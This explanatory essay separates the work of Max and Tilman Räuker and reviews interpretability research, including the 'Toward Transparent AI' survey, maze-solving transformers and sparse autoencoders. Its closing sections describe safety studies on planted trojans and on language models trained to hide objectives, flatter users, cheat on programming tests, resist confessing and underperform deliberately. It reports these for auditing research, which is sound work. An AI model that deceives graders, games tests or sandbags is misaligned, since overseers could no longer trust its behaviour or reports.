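# Max Räuker's AI governance research and the interpretability survey "Toward Transparent AI"

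## Max Räuker, Tilman Räuker and the work of each

Max Räuker and Tilman Räuker work on different parts of AI safety. Tilman Räuker studies what happens inside neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. With Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, he wrote *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of more than 300 published works on how to understand the inner workings of these networks. Max Räuker works on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. At the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he published a questionnaire-based survey of experts on what that field should aim for. Both works are surveys from 2022 with an author named Räuker, so they are easy to credit to one person.

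### The records of authorship

*Toward Transparent AI* lists Tilman Räuker first among its authors, as does the published version, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2023), in the proceedings of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, held in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. ML Anthology's author page *Räuker, Tilman* lists two more papers, both on the internals of small maze-solving networks. The later one cites the survey as part of the research it builds on.

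Max Räuker's record contains no interpretability research. He now works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), and its staff biography, *Max Räuker*, lists the governance survey but no paper on interpretability. Short biographies leave things out, so this would be weak evidence on its own, but the author line of "Toward Transparent AI" already shows that he didn't write it. In *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (2023), Asya Bergal, Linchuan Zhang and colleagues also list a grant to him for governance work, a hub where people in AI governance share documents.

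### Neural networks and what a test score leaves out

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations in units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers and outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are adjustable weights, b is another adjustable number and f is a fixed function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is the layer's latent representation of that input.

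A neural network's weights are set by training, not by hand. Training usually starts from random values, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network performs well, and its developers have a file of millions or billions of weights. They can read every number in the file and still not know what method the network uses.

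Engineers therefore mostly judge a network by its score on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. Tilman Räuker and colleagues give several reasons to distrust a good score. A test set rarely covers everything the network will meet in use, least of all inputs an adversary has designed to make it fail. The network may also have a fault that the score does not measure, such as a harmful bias. Testing can even favour a bad solution. For example, if every photograph of a cow in the test set also shows grass, a network that detects only grass will identify every cow correctly. And an engineer who discovers a fault still has to find where in the weights it lies.

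"Toward Transparent AI" surveys one response to this problem. It defines an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. It covers inner interpretability, meaning methods that explain a network's internal parts rather than its data, inputs, outputs or behaviour as a whole.

### Tilman Räuker's maze studies

After the literature survey, Tilman Räuker turned to experiments. He was one of three primary contributors to the first maze paper, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023). A transformer, the kind of network that underlies modern language models, reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The team wrote each maze as a sequence that listed the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by the start, the goal and the shortest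 path between them. At test time the network received everything except the path and had to produce it.

The share of paths that ended at the goal was a misleading score. The smaller of the two main networks, with about 1.2 million weights, had trained only on mazes without forks. On mazes with forks, 94.5% of its paths ended at the goal, but only 37.5% followed the rules throughout. The rest broke them somewhere, for instance by passing through a wall. The larger network, with about 9.6 million weights and training on forking mazes, reached the goal in 99.2% of cases and followed the rules in 84.0%. A stricter score was enough to expose this fault, but no score on the output can show whether a network contains anything like a map of the maze.

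The team used linear probes to look for a map. A probe is a list of numbers, one for each entry in a latent representation. The researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, and if the total exceeds 0.5, the probe predicts a wall. They trained a separate probe for each side of each cell and applied them all to the latent representation of one symbol, the marker that opens the path. In the larger network, probes at the second layer could reconstruct the whole maze from that symbol. The team also studied attention heads, which are components that draw information from earlier symbols in the sequence. They found some that drew mostly on cells one legal step away from the current position, and called them adjacency heads.

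A successful probe shows that simple arithmetic can extract the information, but the network might not use it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues observed that the ability to solve unfamiliar mazes improved rapidly at the points in training when the maze became easier to decode. This is also a correlation, and they left causal tests of the attention heads to later work.

The second paper, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), provided causal evidence. It appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and Tilman Räuker is the fifth of its eight authors. The team tested whether changing a network's internal record of the maze would change the path it produced. When they switched on the internal signal for a passage that the maze did not contain, the network often produced a path that used that passage.

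They found these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a latent representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each active entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing. In one of their two networks, nicknamed Terry, each passage between cells corresponded to a single feature. In the other, Stan, each passage involved two features, one specific to that passage and one active for all passages. This difference seems to come from how the two networks encode a symbol's place in the sequence, and it may explain why earlier attempts to alter the maze record with linear probes failed.

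The team then turned features up to add a connection or set them to zero to remove one, with 200 examples for each connection. Adding worked better than removing, which they took as a sign that networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Only Terry's results bear on that interpretation, because every removal in Stan failed for an unrelated reason. The mazes in those trials listed more connections than Stan had been trained on, and Stan could not solve mazes that long even without an intervention. Oddly, Stan handled an extra connection in 35% of cases when the researchers added it internally, but failed when the same connection appeared in the written maze.

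Both studies used networks of under 20 million weights, and the second used grids of at most seven by seven cells. Spies and colleagues leave open whether the difference between adding and removing holds elsewhere. A later paper, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), cites the second study for its causal result but attributes the single-symbol maze record and the adjacency heads to a different team, Nolte and colleagues, though both match findings in the 2023 paper, which introduced the heads under that name.

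### Max Räuker's career in AI governance

According to TU Darmstadt's staff page *Max Räuker*, he studied biology in Hanover and cognitive science in Osnabrück before joining the university's group on models of higher cognition. There he compared how the human brain and current machine-learning systems solve problems, which is the part of his listed work closest to Tilman Räuker's subject. The page describes his motive as wanting to understand intelligence "in order to positively shape the prospects of increasingly general artificial intelligence". It also mentions his involvement in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

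In his biography on the movement's online forum, where he writes as MaxRa, Max adds that his earlier research was on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and on how confident people are in their judgements. He says his main worries about AI are technical failures and coordination failures. The second worry is a natural reason to move from cognitive science to governance, because better engineering alone does not stop companies or states from racing each other.

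Much of the work Max Räuker joined rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care about AI governance because they think decisions about very capable AI could set the course of history for a long time, or end it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Publications* page, the organisation's AI Governance and Strategy team wrote to 229 people for the 2022 expert survey, all of whom it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance.

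In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which financed projects meant to benefit the long-run future, awarded Max Räuker $15,000. The money covered a part-time stipend for a trial period and paid developers to maintain and improve the document-sharing hub. The grant was small by the fund's standards. Bergal and colleagues report 327 grants worth $12.16 million over sixteen months, an average of about $37,000 each. The fund has since closed, and EA Funds announces a Transformative AI Fund to replace it in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

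He was also a European Technology Policy Fellow with Talos, and at Future Matters he co-led another expert survey, on gaps in AI governance. LawAI mentions that survey but gives no title or results, so it cannot yet be used as evidence of where the gaps are.

The same holds for his research in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, which pairs new researchers with mentors and now runs in twelve-week cohorts. His topic there was technical AI governance, which Reuel and colleagues define in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* as technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. Such work can identify where intervention is needed, assess whether a proposed measure would succeed, or provide ways to enforce it. For example, a law limiting the computing power a company may use to train a model achieves little unless inspectors can measure how much the company used.

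More of his later work can be seen at the AI Policy Bulletin, a digital magazine he co-founded. Civic Tech Guide's *AI Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes the magazine's subject as the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Reletter's *AI Policy Bulletin Newsletter* lists 31 issues of the newsletter by mid-2026 and says it was founded about two years earlier. One recent article argues that mid-sized countries depend too heavily on AI systems they neither own nor control. Another warns that the European Union is running out of time to make its AI Act a model for the rest of the world.

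As a programmes manager at LawAI, he handles research fellowships and research hiring for the EU team. Since the 2022 survey, a good part of his work has gone into things that other researchers use, such as the hub, the magazine and the fellowships.

### How the two surveys differ as evidence

A literature survey and an expert survey can be wrong in different ways. Nearly every factual claim in a literature survey cites a paper that readers can check, so the survey is about as reliable as those papers and the authors' selection of them. Its main weakness is that it misses unpublished work. Researchers tend to publish methods that worked, so a review of published methods will make a field look more successful than it is unless its authors correct for this. The authors also make judgements about the field, and even in a survey with 300 references, readers have to weigh the arguments for those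 judgements.

An expert survey is good evidence of what respondents believed when they answered and how much they disagreed, which is useful to know in a young field where much of the thinking is never published. It is weaker evidence that those beliefs are true. We can judge a weather forecaster's confidence by comparing thousands of past forecasts with the weather, but experts on the governance of very advanced AI have no comparable record because most of the events they have in mind have not happened.

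Rethink Priorities looked for respondents who knew about longtermist AI governance, and such people will mostly be sympathetic to longtermism. A lawyer who works on present-day discrimination by algorithms might rank the field's aims quite differently, but would probably not have received the questionnaire. Even complete agreement among the respondents would therefore reflect only one school of thought.

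## How the literature survey classifies ways of looking inside a network

*Toward Transparent AI* covers only inner interpretability, the part of interpretability research that looks inside a network. It leaves out black-box methods, which study a system only through its inputs and outputs, and input attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, contributed to the result. Räuker and colleagues don't consider these methods less valuable for safety. They chose inner interpretability because it was attracting a lot of interest and because it suits particular jobs, such as editing a network by hand or finding latent knowledge, which is information a network has learned but doesn't show in its outputs.

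"Toward Transparent AI" sorts methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. Within each part, it separates intrinsic methods, which developers build in during training, from post hoc methods, which they apply afterwards. The survey sorts by part first because an engineer with a goal usually cares more about how a technique operates on a network than about when it is used. For example, someone who wants to remove a bias needs to know whether a method will identify a neuron to switch off or a set of weights to change.

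The four review sections contain 21 subsections. Eighteen describe families of methods, and three describe hazards, which are properties that make networks harder to interpret.

| Part of the network | Intrinsic methods | Post hoc methods | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Weight masking | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Dataset-based methods, feature synthesis, perturbation and ablation, gradient-based attribution | Polysemantic neurons, frivolous neurons |
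| Subnetworks | Sparsity, modularity | Modular partitioning, circuits analysis | |
| Latent representations | Self-explaining models, adversarial training, disentanglement | Concept vectors, probing, representation comparison | |

The table has room for 17 families. The remaining one, the study of tokens and attention in transformers, can be intrinsic or post hoc.

### Weights

Researchers use weight masking to find which weights a network needs for a task. They keep the trained network's weights fixed and attach an adjustable switch to each one. They then train the switches to turn off as many weights as possible while the network still performs well on one kind of data, such as pictures of dogs. The weights that stay on form a subnetwork that can do the task alone. Räuker and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the subnetwork specialises in the task. This slightly overstates the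 evidence, because a weight that helps to detect edges would stay on for almost any kind of picture. Researchers would have to compare the masks for several tasks to see which weights serve only one.

The intrinsic alternative is continual learning, which aims to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. Some techniques do this by letting different weights specialise in different tasks, so an observer can describe each weight by its task. But these techniques were not developed to make networks easier to interpret, and in 2022 using them for interpretability was still mostly a suggestion for future work.

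Frivolous weights are a hazard for both approaches. Engineers can often delete nearly all of a network's weights with little or no loss in performance, though they sometimes have to train it a little more afterwards. A researcher may therefore be trying to explain a weight that has no function.

### Neurons

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If these are all photographs of dogs, the neuron may detect dogs. Network dissection tests this more exactly, using images in which people have labelled each region. It compares the region where the neuron is active, A, with the region that carries a given label, B. The score is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. Later versions also try combinations of labels, such as "water but not blue". None of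 these methods can find a concept that is missing from the dataset or its labels.

Feature synthesis avoids that limit by constructing the input instead of relying on existing photographs. Researchers start from an arbitrary image, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. The synthesised images may still be less informative than real ones. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which real images that strongly activated a neuron helped people predict its responses better than synthesised images did.

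To find out what a network uses a neuron for, and not just what excites it, researchers ablate the neuron, meaning they switch it off, and measure what changes. If that neuron alone detects dogs, the network should get worse at recognising dogs. The effect depends on the context and on which other neurons are off. Researchers can average it over many combinations of other ablated neurons, which gives a number called a Shapley value. One group used Shapley values to find neurons it could remove to reduce bias, but these values are limited as causal explanations. Gradient-based attribution estimates a neuron's influence without switching it off, from how fast the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. The estimate treats the network as linear around one point, so it can be badly wrong about large changes.

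Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. A researcher who sees only the response to cats will describe such a neuron incorrectly, and adversaries can exploit these neurons to fool the network. Why they form was an open question in 2022. One hypothesis was that they let a network represent information more efficiently, in which case removing them might reduce performance.

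Frivolous neurons, like frivolous weights, have no important effect on the network. Engineers can simply remove the prunable ones, and can remove the redundant ones by rearranging the weights. Redundancy is a particular problem for ablation, because if two neurons do the same work, switching off either one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

### Subnetworks

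Sparsity methods remove weights from a network or train it to use few of them, which makes the relationships between neurons easier to trace. In some cases they cut the number of weights almost a hundredfold with little loss of performance. They do not necessarily make the neurons themselves clearer. Researchers who dissected pruned networks found that single neurons were no easier to interpret.

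Modularity divides the network into parts that people can study separately. Developers can build separate branches into it, or leave the modules connected but make them compete for access to information. Researchers can also look for modules in a finished network by grouping neurons according to the weights between them or how they respond to data. Räuker and colleagues report very limited success with this post hoc approach.

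Circuits analysis is less ambitious and focuses on circuits, small parts of a network that can each be understood as performing one task. A circuit may consist of just a few neurons and the weights between them. Researchers find circuits with the tools already described, such as masks and ablation, and then work out what each piece contributes. Many of the successes up to 2022 involved toy models and took experts a lot of work, so "Toward Transparent AI" says that practical uses would probably require automation.

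Only one of the survey's 21 subsections is about circuits. The authors pointed this out when they announced the survey because they thought the AI safety community was giving circuits disproportionate attention. The ratio shows that other methods exist, but it does not measure how much research each one receives or deserves. Someone else could have split circuits into several subsections, and the subsection on tokens and attention also covers circuits in transformers.

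### Latent representations

Disentanglement methods train a network so that each neuron in a layer stands for one recognisable concept. In a concept bottleneck, for example, people choose the concepts in advance, and the network must predict them at an intermediate layer before it produces its answer. A doctor could then see which symptoms a diagnosis rested on. The main problem is leakage, where information about other things gets through the bottleneck. Unsupervised disentanglement, which doesn't use chosen concepts, has a more basic problem, because it is mathematically impossible unless researchers make assumptions about both the model and the data.

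Concept vectors address the same problem after training. Researchers collect inputs that show a concept, record the latent representations they produce, and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to the concept, instead of forcing it into one neuron. This works best if different concepts have independent directions, but a layer of n neurons has only n independent directions, and there is evidence that networks represent many more concepts than that. They appear to use directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The same direction can also correspond to unrelated concepts at different activation sizes.

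Probing, which the first maze study used to look for a map, has three steps:

1. Collect examples that differ in the quality of interest, such as sentences in the past and present tense.
2. Run them through the network and record the latent representations.
3. Train a second, usually simple model to predict the quality from those representations.

As in the maze study, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe found, and a failed probe may have been too weak to find information that was there. Räuker and colleagues therefore recommend careful controls and cite work that combines probing with experiments that alter the data to see whether performance changes.

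The other families also have problems with faithfulness. Self-explaining models give reasons for their outputs, such as a typical example that an image resembles, but those reasons may not be what produced the output. Attention maps, which show how much a transformer draws on each earlier symbol, can mislead in the same way. Representation comparison measures how similar two networks' layers are, but different measures often disagree. One benchmark tested whether these measures respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore changes that do not. Two of the most common measures each failed one half of the test.

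### How far to trust the map

Sorting by part of the network separates methods that belong together. Continual learning appears under both weights and neurons, and weight masks appear under both weights and subnetworks. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge this and provide cross-references. Later reviews still sorted by part but listed the techniques separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies research by the causal unit studied and, separately, by how researchers search for the relevant units. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, first define the objects inside a language model and then say which objects each method applies to. With two lists, ablation needs only one entry, even if it works on several parts of a network.

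A more serious limit is that the authors did not follow a fixed search with rules for what to include. They found papers using shared documents, one author's accumulated knowledge of the field, and Connected Papers, a website that maps papers by their citation links. This is a reasonable way to write an introduction to a field, but a method's absence from the survey is weak evidence that nobody had tried it, and the number of citations for a family of methods is a poor guide to its size. The survey also reflects some of the authors' own interests. The parts on frivolous neurons, modular partitioning and adversaries built with interpretability tools all draw on earlier papers by Stephen Casper.

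### Sparse autoencoders

The most important change since 2022 is the rise of sparse autoencoders, which the second maze study used to find the signals for individual passages. Researchers train one on the latent representations of a finished network. For a representation x, it calculates a longer list z = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are adjustable and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z as a weighted sum of learned directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give the quantity that training minimises:

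‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here x′ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity in z, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each representation from few active features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If a network represents many concepts in overlapping directions, this procedure should separate them.

The literature survey cites evidence that superposition limits concept vectors. Under disentanglement, it also cites an early version of the solution, *SPINE* (2017), which used a sparse autoencoder to make word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) easier for people to interpret. But the survey has no category that fits this method. It classes disentanglement as intrinsic, meaning done during training, while a modern sparse autoencoder disentangles a network that has finished training. *SPINE* also worked on existing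 word embeddings, so it was already a poor fit for the category.

Newer reviews give sparse autoencoders much more space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Casper co-wrote, places them under sparse dictionary learning. It describes this as the most popular family of methods for decomposing a network without labels. Zhang and colleagues go further and list the sparse autoencoder feature as a basic object of study, alongside the neuron and the attention head. They also devote a section to steering, which means changing a network's internal values to alter its behaviour. The 2022 survey mentions steering mostly as a use for other methods. Sparse autoencoders also have their own reviews, beginning with *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

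The features that sparse autoencoders find may not be real parts of the network's computation, however popular the method is. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and noted that a feature can have a clear meaning to people, or be useful for controlling a model, without the model relying on it. In several tests, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained networks. Such scores therefore cannot show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

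Successful interventions can also be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a network's answer by combining two components. The first correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the second was normally dormant but could affect the output. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, so it changed the answer through a route the network had not been using.

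Simpler methods also sometimes work better. On a benchmark for making a language model answer in a chosen language, a direction calculated straight from the model's latent representations scored 84.5, while one calculated from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a researcher who already knows which concept to look for should probably try the simple method first. The case for using sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows in advance what the network represents.

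### Links with robustness and other fields

Räuker and colleagues believe they were the first to survey a set of connections between interpretability and five other subjects. Continual learning and modularity have the clearest connection, since both encourage parts of a network to specialise. Compression helps because it removes unnecessary neurons. In one study the remaining neurons were easier to interpret, and other researchers have used measures of interpretability to decide what to remove. Human vision is linked to adversarial robustness, because networks that imitate some of its properties are harder to fool, and networks trained to be hard to fool are better models of it.

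The connection with adversarial robustness gets the most attention. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Adversarial training includes such examples in the training data to make the network robust against them. The authors divide the connection into four parts:

1. More interpretable networks are more robust. Several techniques for making it clearer which parts of an input matter also make a network harder to fool.
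2. More robust networks are more interpretable. After adversarial training, for example, feature synthesis produces clearer images.
3. Interpretability tools can help people design adversarial examples. If a tool lets someone predict what will fool a network, it has revealed something true about it.
4. Adversarial examples can themselves serve as interpretability tools, because they show which features a network responds to. Researchers also use them to detect trojans, which are faults that somebody has planted deliberately.

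A few good demonstrations are enough to establish the last two claims, which are about what tools can do. The first two are general claims about networks and need an explanation. One possible explanation is superposition. Suppose a feature overlaps with many others by small amounts εᵢ. An attacker who activates each of those others by a small amount δᵢ changes the target feature by Σδᵢεᵢ, which can be large even though every term is tiny. A network with less superposition should then be harder to fool and easier to interpret.

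Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found support for this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a realistic image classifier, ResNet-18, so there they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions' activations more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

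Bereska and colleagues cite the literature survey for the idea that interpretability and robustness could be "two sides of the same coin", but their own results were more complicated. They measured each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder and calculated an effective number of features, F = exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ). They then divided F by the number of neurons to measure superposition. For 100 equally active features in 50 neurons, F is 100 and the superposition score is 2. Adversarial training lowered this score when the task was hard or the network was small, but could raise it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity.

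These findings may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks had far fewer neurons than features, and their image classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Both look like cases of limited capacity, where Bereska and colleagues would also expect superposition to fall. If so, superposition explains the link between robustness and interpretability in some networks but not all. Both teams used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition in realistic networks, so their conclusions about those networks depend on how well the autoencoders recover the networks' actual features.

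## The literature survey's case for interpretability and its criticism of the field

Räuker and colleagues argue for interpretability on the grounds that all testing before a system is in use can only measure a proxy for how well it will perform. A test set can miss a model's flaws or even reward them. The cow detector that only recognises grass is a harmless example. A more serious one is a model that learns to deceive the people who grade it, which may score as well as an honest model or better.

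The survey also argues that people who could see inside a network could search for flaws that nobody had listed in advance. For example, no dataset contains every type of offensive sentence, and nobody can write a rule that identifies them all, but people usually recognise one when they see it. A tool that showed them what makes a model fail would let them use that ability on cases missing from the test set.

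Most engineers would agree that tests are proxies and that they miss things. The argument therefore depends on whether interpretability tools help people find flaws that nobody thought to test for, which only experiments can show. Methods that rely on datasets are poorly suited to finding such flaws because they miss whatever is absent from their data.

Räuker and colleagues say interpretability could also help engineers fix bugs, regulators write rules and investigators assign responsibility after an accident. People might learn new things about a subject by studying a network that is better at it than they are, a goal known as microscope AI.

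"Toward Transparent AI" acknowledges that these benefits carry a risk. Debugging a network or better understanding how it works can make it more capable. If capabilities grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, interpretability research could make AI more dangerous. Räuker and colleagues would like tools that improve understanding without improving performance, and they want safety to guide the choice of projects. Improving one without the other will be hard, because they also hope interpretability will help fix bugs, and a network with fewer bugs usually performs better.

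### Deception and latent knowledge

The survey defines deception broadly, as passing false or incomplete information along some channel, for example to a person, with or without intent. Latent knowledge is a closely related idea. A language model might repeat the myth that bats are blind in one context but not in another, which suggests that it has the correct information but doesn't always use it. If people could read that information directly, they would know when to distrust the model's answers.

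Räuker and colleagues concede three difficulties:

1. By definition, nobody can identify deception or latent knowledge from a model's behaviour in deployment alone.
2. The network may use different concepts from ours, so someone has to translate between them.
3. Where a system is better than any human at a task, it is unclear how far a human can interpret it.

The first difficulty is also the main reason to study a model's internals. But it limits testing less than it seems to, because testers can put a model in situations that never arise in ordinary use. In the largest recent comparison, this kind of testing exposed more hidden behaviour than studying internals did.

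The other two difficulties raise the question of whether a network contains anything people could understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the name Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's algorithm, and they argue that it has no prospect of success without this principle. A tool that works on today's models is some evidence for the principle, but not much evidence that it holds for systems far more capable than people.

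### The criticism of research practice

In the abstract of the current version, Räuker and colleagues argue that "the status quo in interpretability research is largely unproductive". In the July 2022 abstract, they called for more work on diagnostics, benchmarking and robustness, but did not criticize the field as harshly. Their advice has changed little since then. They support their criticism with arguments and examples, but do not count how many papers have the faults they describe.

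"Toward Transparent AI" mainly criticizes researchers for treating hypotheses as conclusions. They use a method to find a plausible role for a neuron, then stop without testing it. The survey cites several cases in which others easily found counterexamples to a convincing explanation. Räuker and colleagues argue that an interpretation proves useful only when someone uses it to make a prediction that could have failed, and the prediction holds. Even then, it is valid only for the kind of data in the test.

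Researchers often make the problem worse by cherry-picking the neurons or circuits that their method explained best. "Toward Transparent AI" recommends choosing neurons or tasks at random and reporting the average result. Where a failure would be serious or an adversary is likely, it recommends reporting the worst case.

Many demonstrations also use small networks on easy tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. Engineers could often replace such a network with a simpler program that they already understand, so explaining it has little practical value. Larger networks have too many parts for experts to experiment on each one by hand.

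Finally, the field had no widely accepted benchmarks in 2022. This helped the other faults persist, because readers could not compare a method's best examples with its results on a common test.

### An invented dog neuron

An example with invented numbers shows how an interpretation can be partly right. Suppose researchers show an image classifier 1,000 pictures, of which 100 contain dogs. One neuron fires on 90 of the dog pictures and on 60 of the 900 others. The 20 pictures that activate it most all show dogs, so they call it a dog neuron. When they switch it off, the network's accuracy on dogs falls from 92% to 91%.

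| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron fires more often for dogs than for other things | It fires on 90% of dog pictures and about 7% of the others | Survives |
| When the neuron fires, the picture shows a dog | Only 90 of 150 firings, or 60%, are for dogs | Fails |
| The network needs this neuron to recognise dogs | Accuracy on dogs falls by one point without it | Fails |
| The network does not use this neuron for dogs | Accuracy on dogs falls by one point without it | Undecided, because other neurons may do the same work |

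For their ablation test, Räuker and colleagues assume a neuron that "robustly and uniquely" detects dogs. The invented neuron does not detect dogs uniquely, and perhaps not robustly either. The researcher would have to look at the 60 other pictures to find out what it does detect. If most of them show cats and bears, the neuron may respond to fur.

The 60% figure also depends on the mix of pictures. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 showed dogs and the neuron fired at the same rates, it would fire for about 9 pictures of dogs and 66 other pictures. Only 12% of its firings would be for dogs, even though the network had not changed.

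### Planted flaws in image classifiers

No one knows all the flaws in a real network, so it is hard to tell whether a flaw reported by a tool is real, and harder to tell what the tool missed. Räuker and colleagues therefore propose that researchers plant a flaw in a network and measure whether a tool helps people find it. This tests usefulness more directly than asking whether people find an explanation reasonable.

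Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the survey, soon tried this with other colleagues. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), they planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels. Small patches triggered four of them, so that the network labelled a picture with a smiley emoji as a bullfrog. Textures or styles, such as jaguar spots across the whole image, triggered another four. Ordinary objects triggered the last four, so that the network labelled pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

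The team planted the trojans by altering a small fraction of the training images, about one in 3,000 for each patch or style. They then ran nine tools that synthesise images to trigger a chosen output, seven from earlier work and two of their own. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine tools, for a total of 1,000 participants.

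The best tools did clearly better than random guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for the style trojans. People who saw all the tools' images did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Images made to excite neurons inside the network helped less than images made to excite the output for the wrong label, which is evidence against the idea that looking deeper into a network always reveals more.

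The task was easier than real debugging. Planted trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, the tools were given the wrong label to aim for, and the test supplied a list of eight possible causes, which an engineer with a faulty network would not have. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 12 trojans and one survey format are a narrow basis for dismissing a tool. Casper had also helped develop several of the best-performing tools, so an independent replication would be useful.

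### Hidden behaviours in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the same idea to deception. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The successful teams could search the model's training data as well as its internals, so their success does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The same people also could not repeat the experiment once they knew the answer.

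Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and cheating on programming tests. They trained each behaviour into a large language model using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess. One model for each combination of behaviour and training methods makes 56.

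The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model it was investigating. In each condition it also had one extra tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The best gave the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format, while a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. Another made the model write the user's next message. With this tool, a model that had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent its clue.

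Tools that used the model's internals did worse. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Their one clear success was on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where they raised the agent's successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. With two of the best black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15.

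Much of the black-box tools' advantage came from the variety of their prompts, since simple versions of the same three tools, without a second model writing the prompts, did no better than chat. The sparse autoencoder tool drew on only 50 generic prompts, which may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws. The comparison therefore doesn't quite isolate the difference between examining a model's internals and testing it from outside. A fairer test would give both kinds of tool the same prompts.

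AuditBench also gives a reason to judge tools by whether their users succeed. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems. The agent saw this evidence, asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have connected the features to the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models on narrow behaviours, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself. They also cite another auditing experiment, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Detecting some hidden behaviours may therefore still require access to the internals, even though the best black-box tools performed better in this comparison.

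### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

By 2025, researchers inside the field were making similar criticisms. Sharkey and colleagues, a large group that includes researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, treat describing what a component does and validating that description as separate steps, just as the survey distinguishes a hypothesis from a conclusion. They also think the field still has a long way to go.

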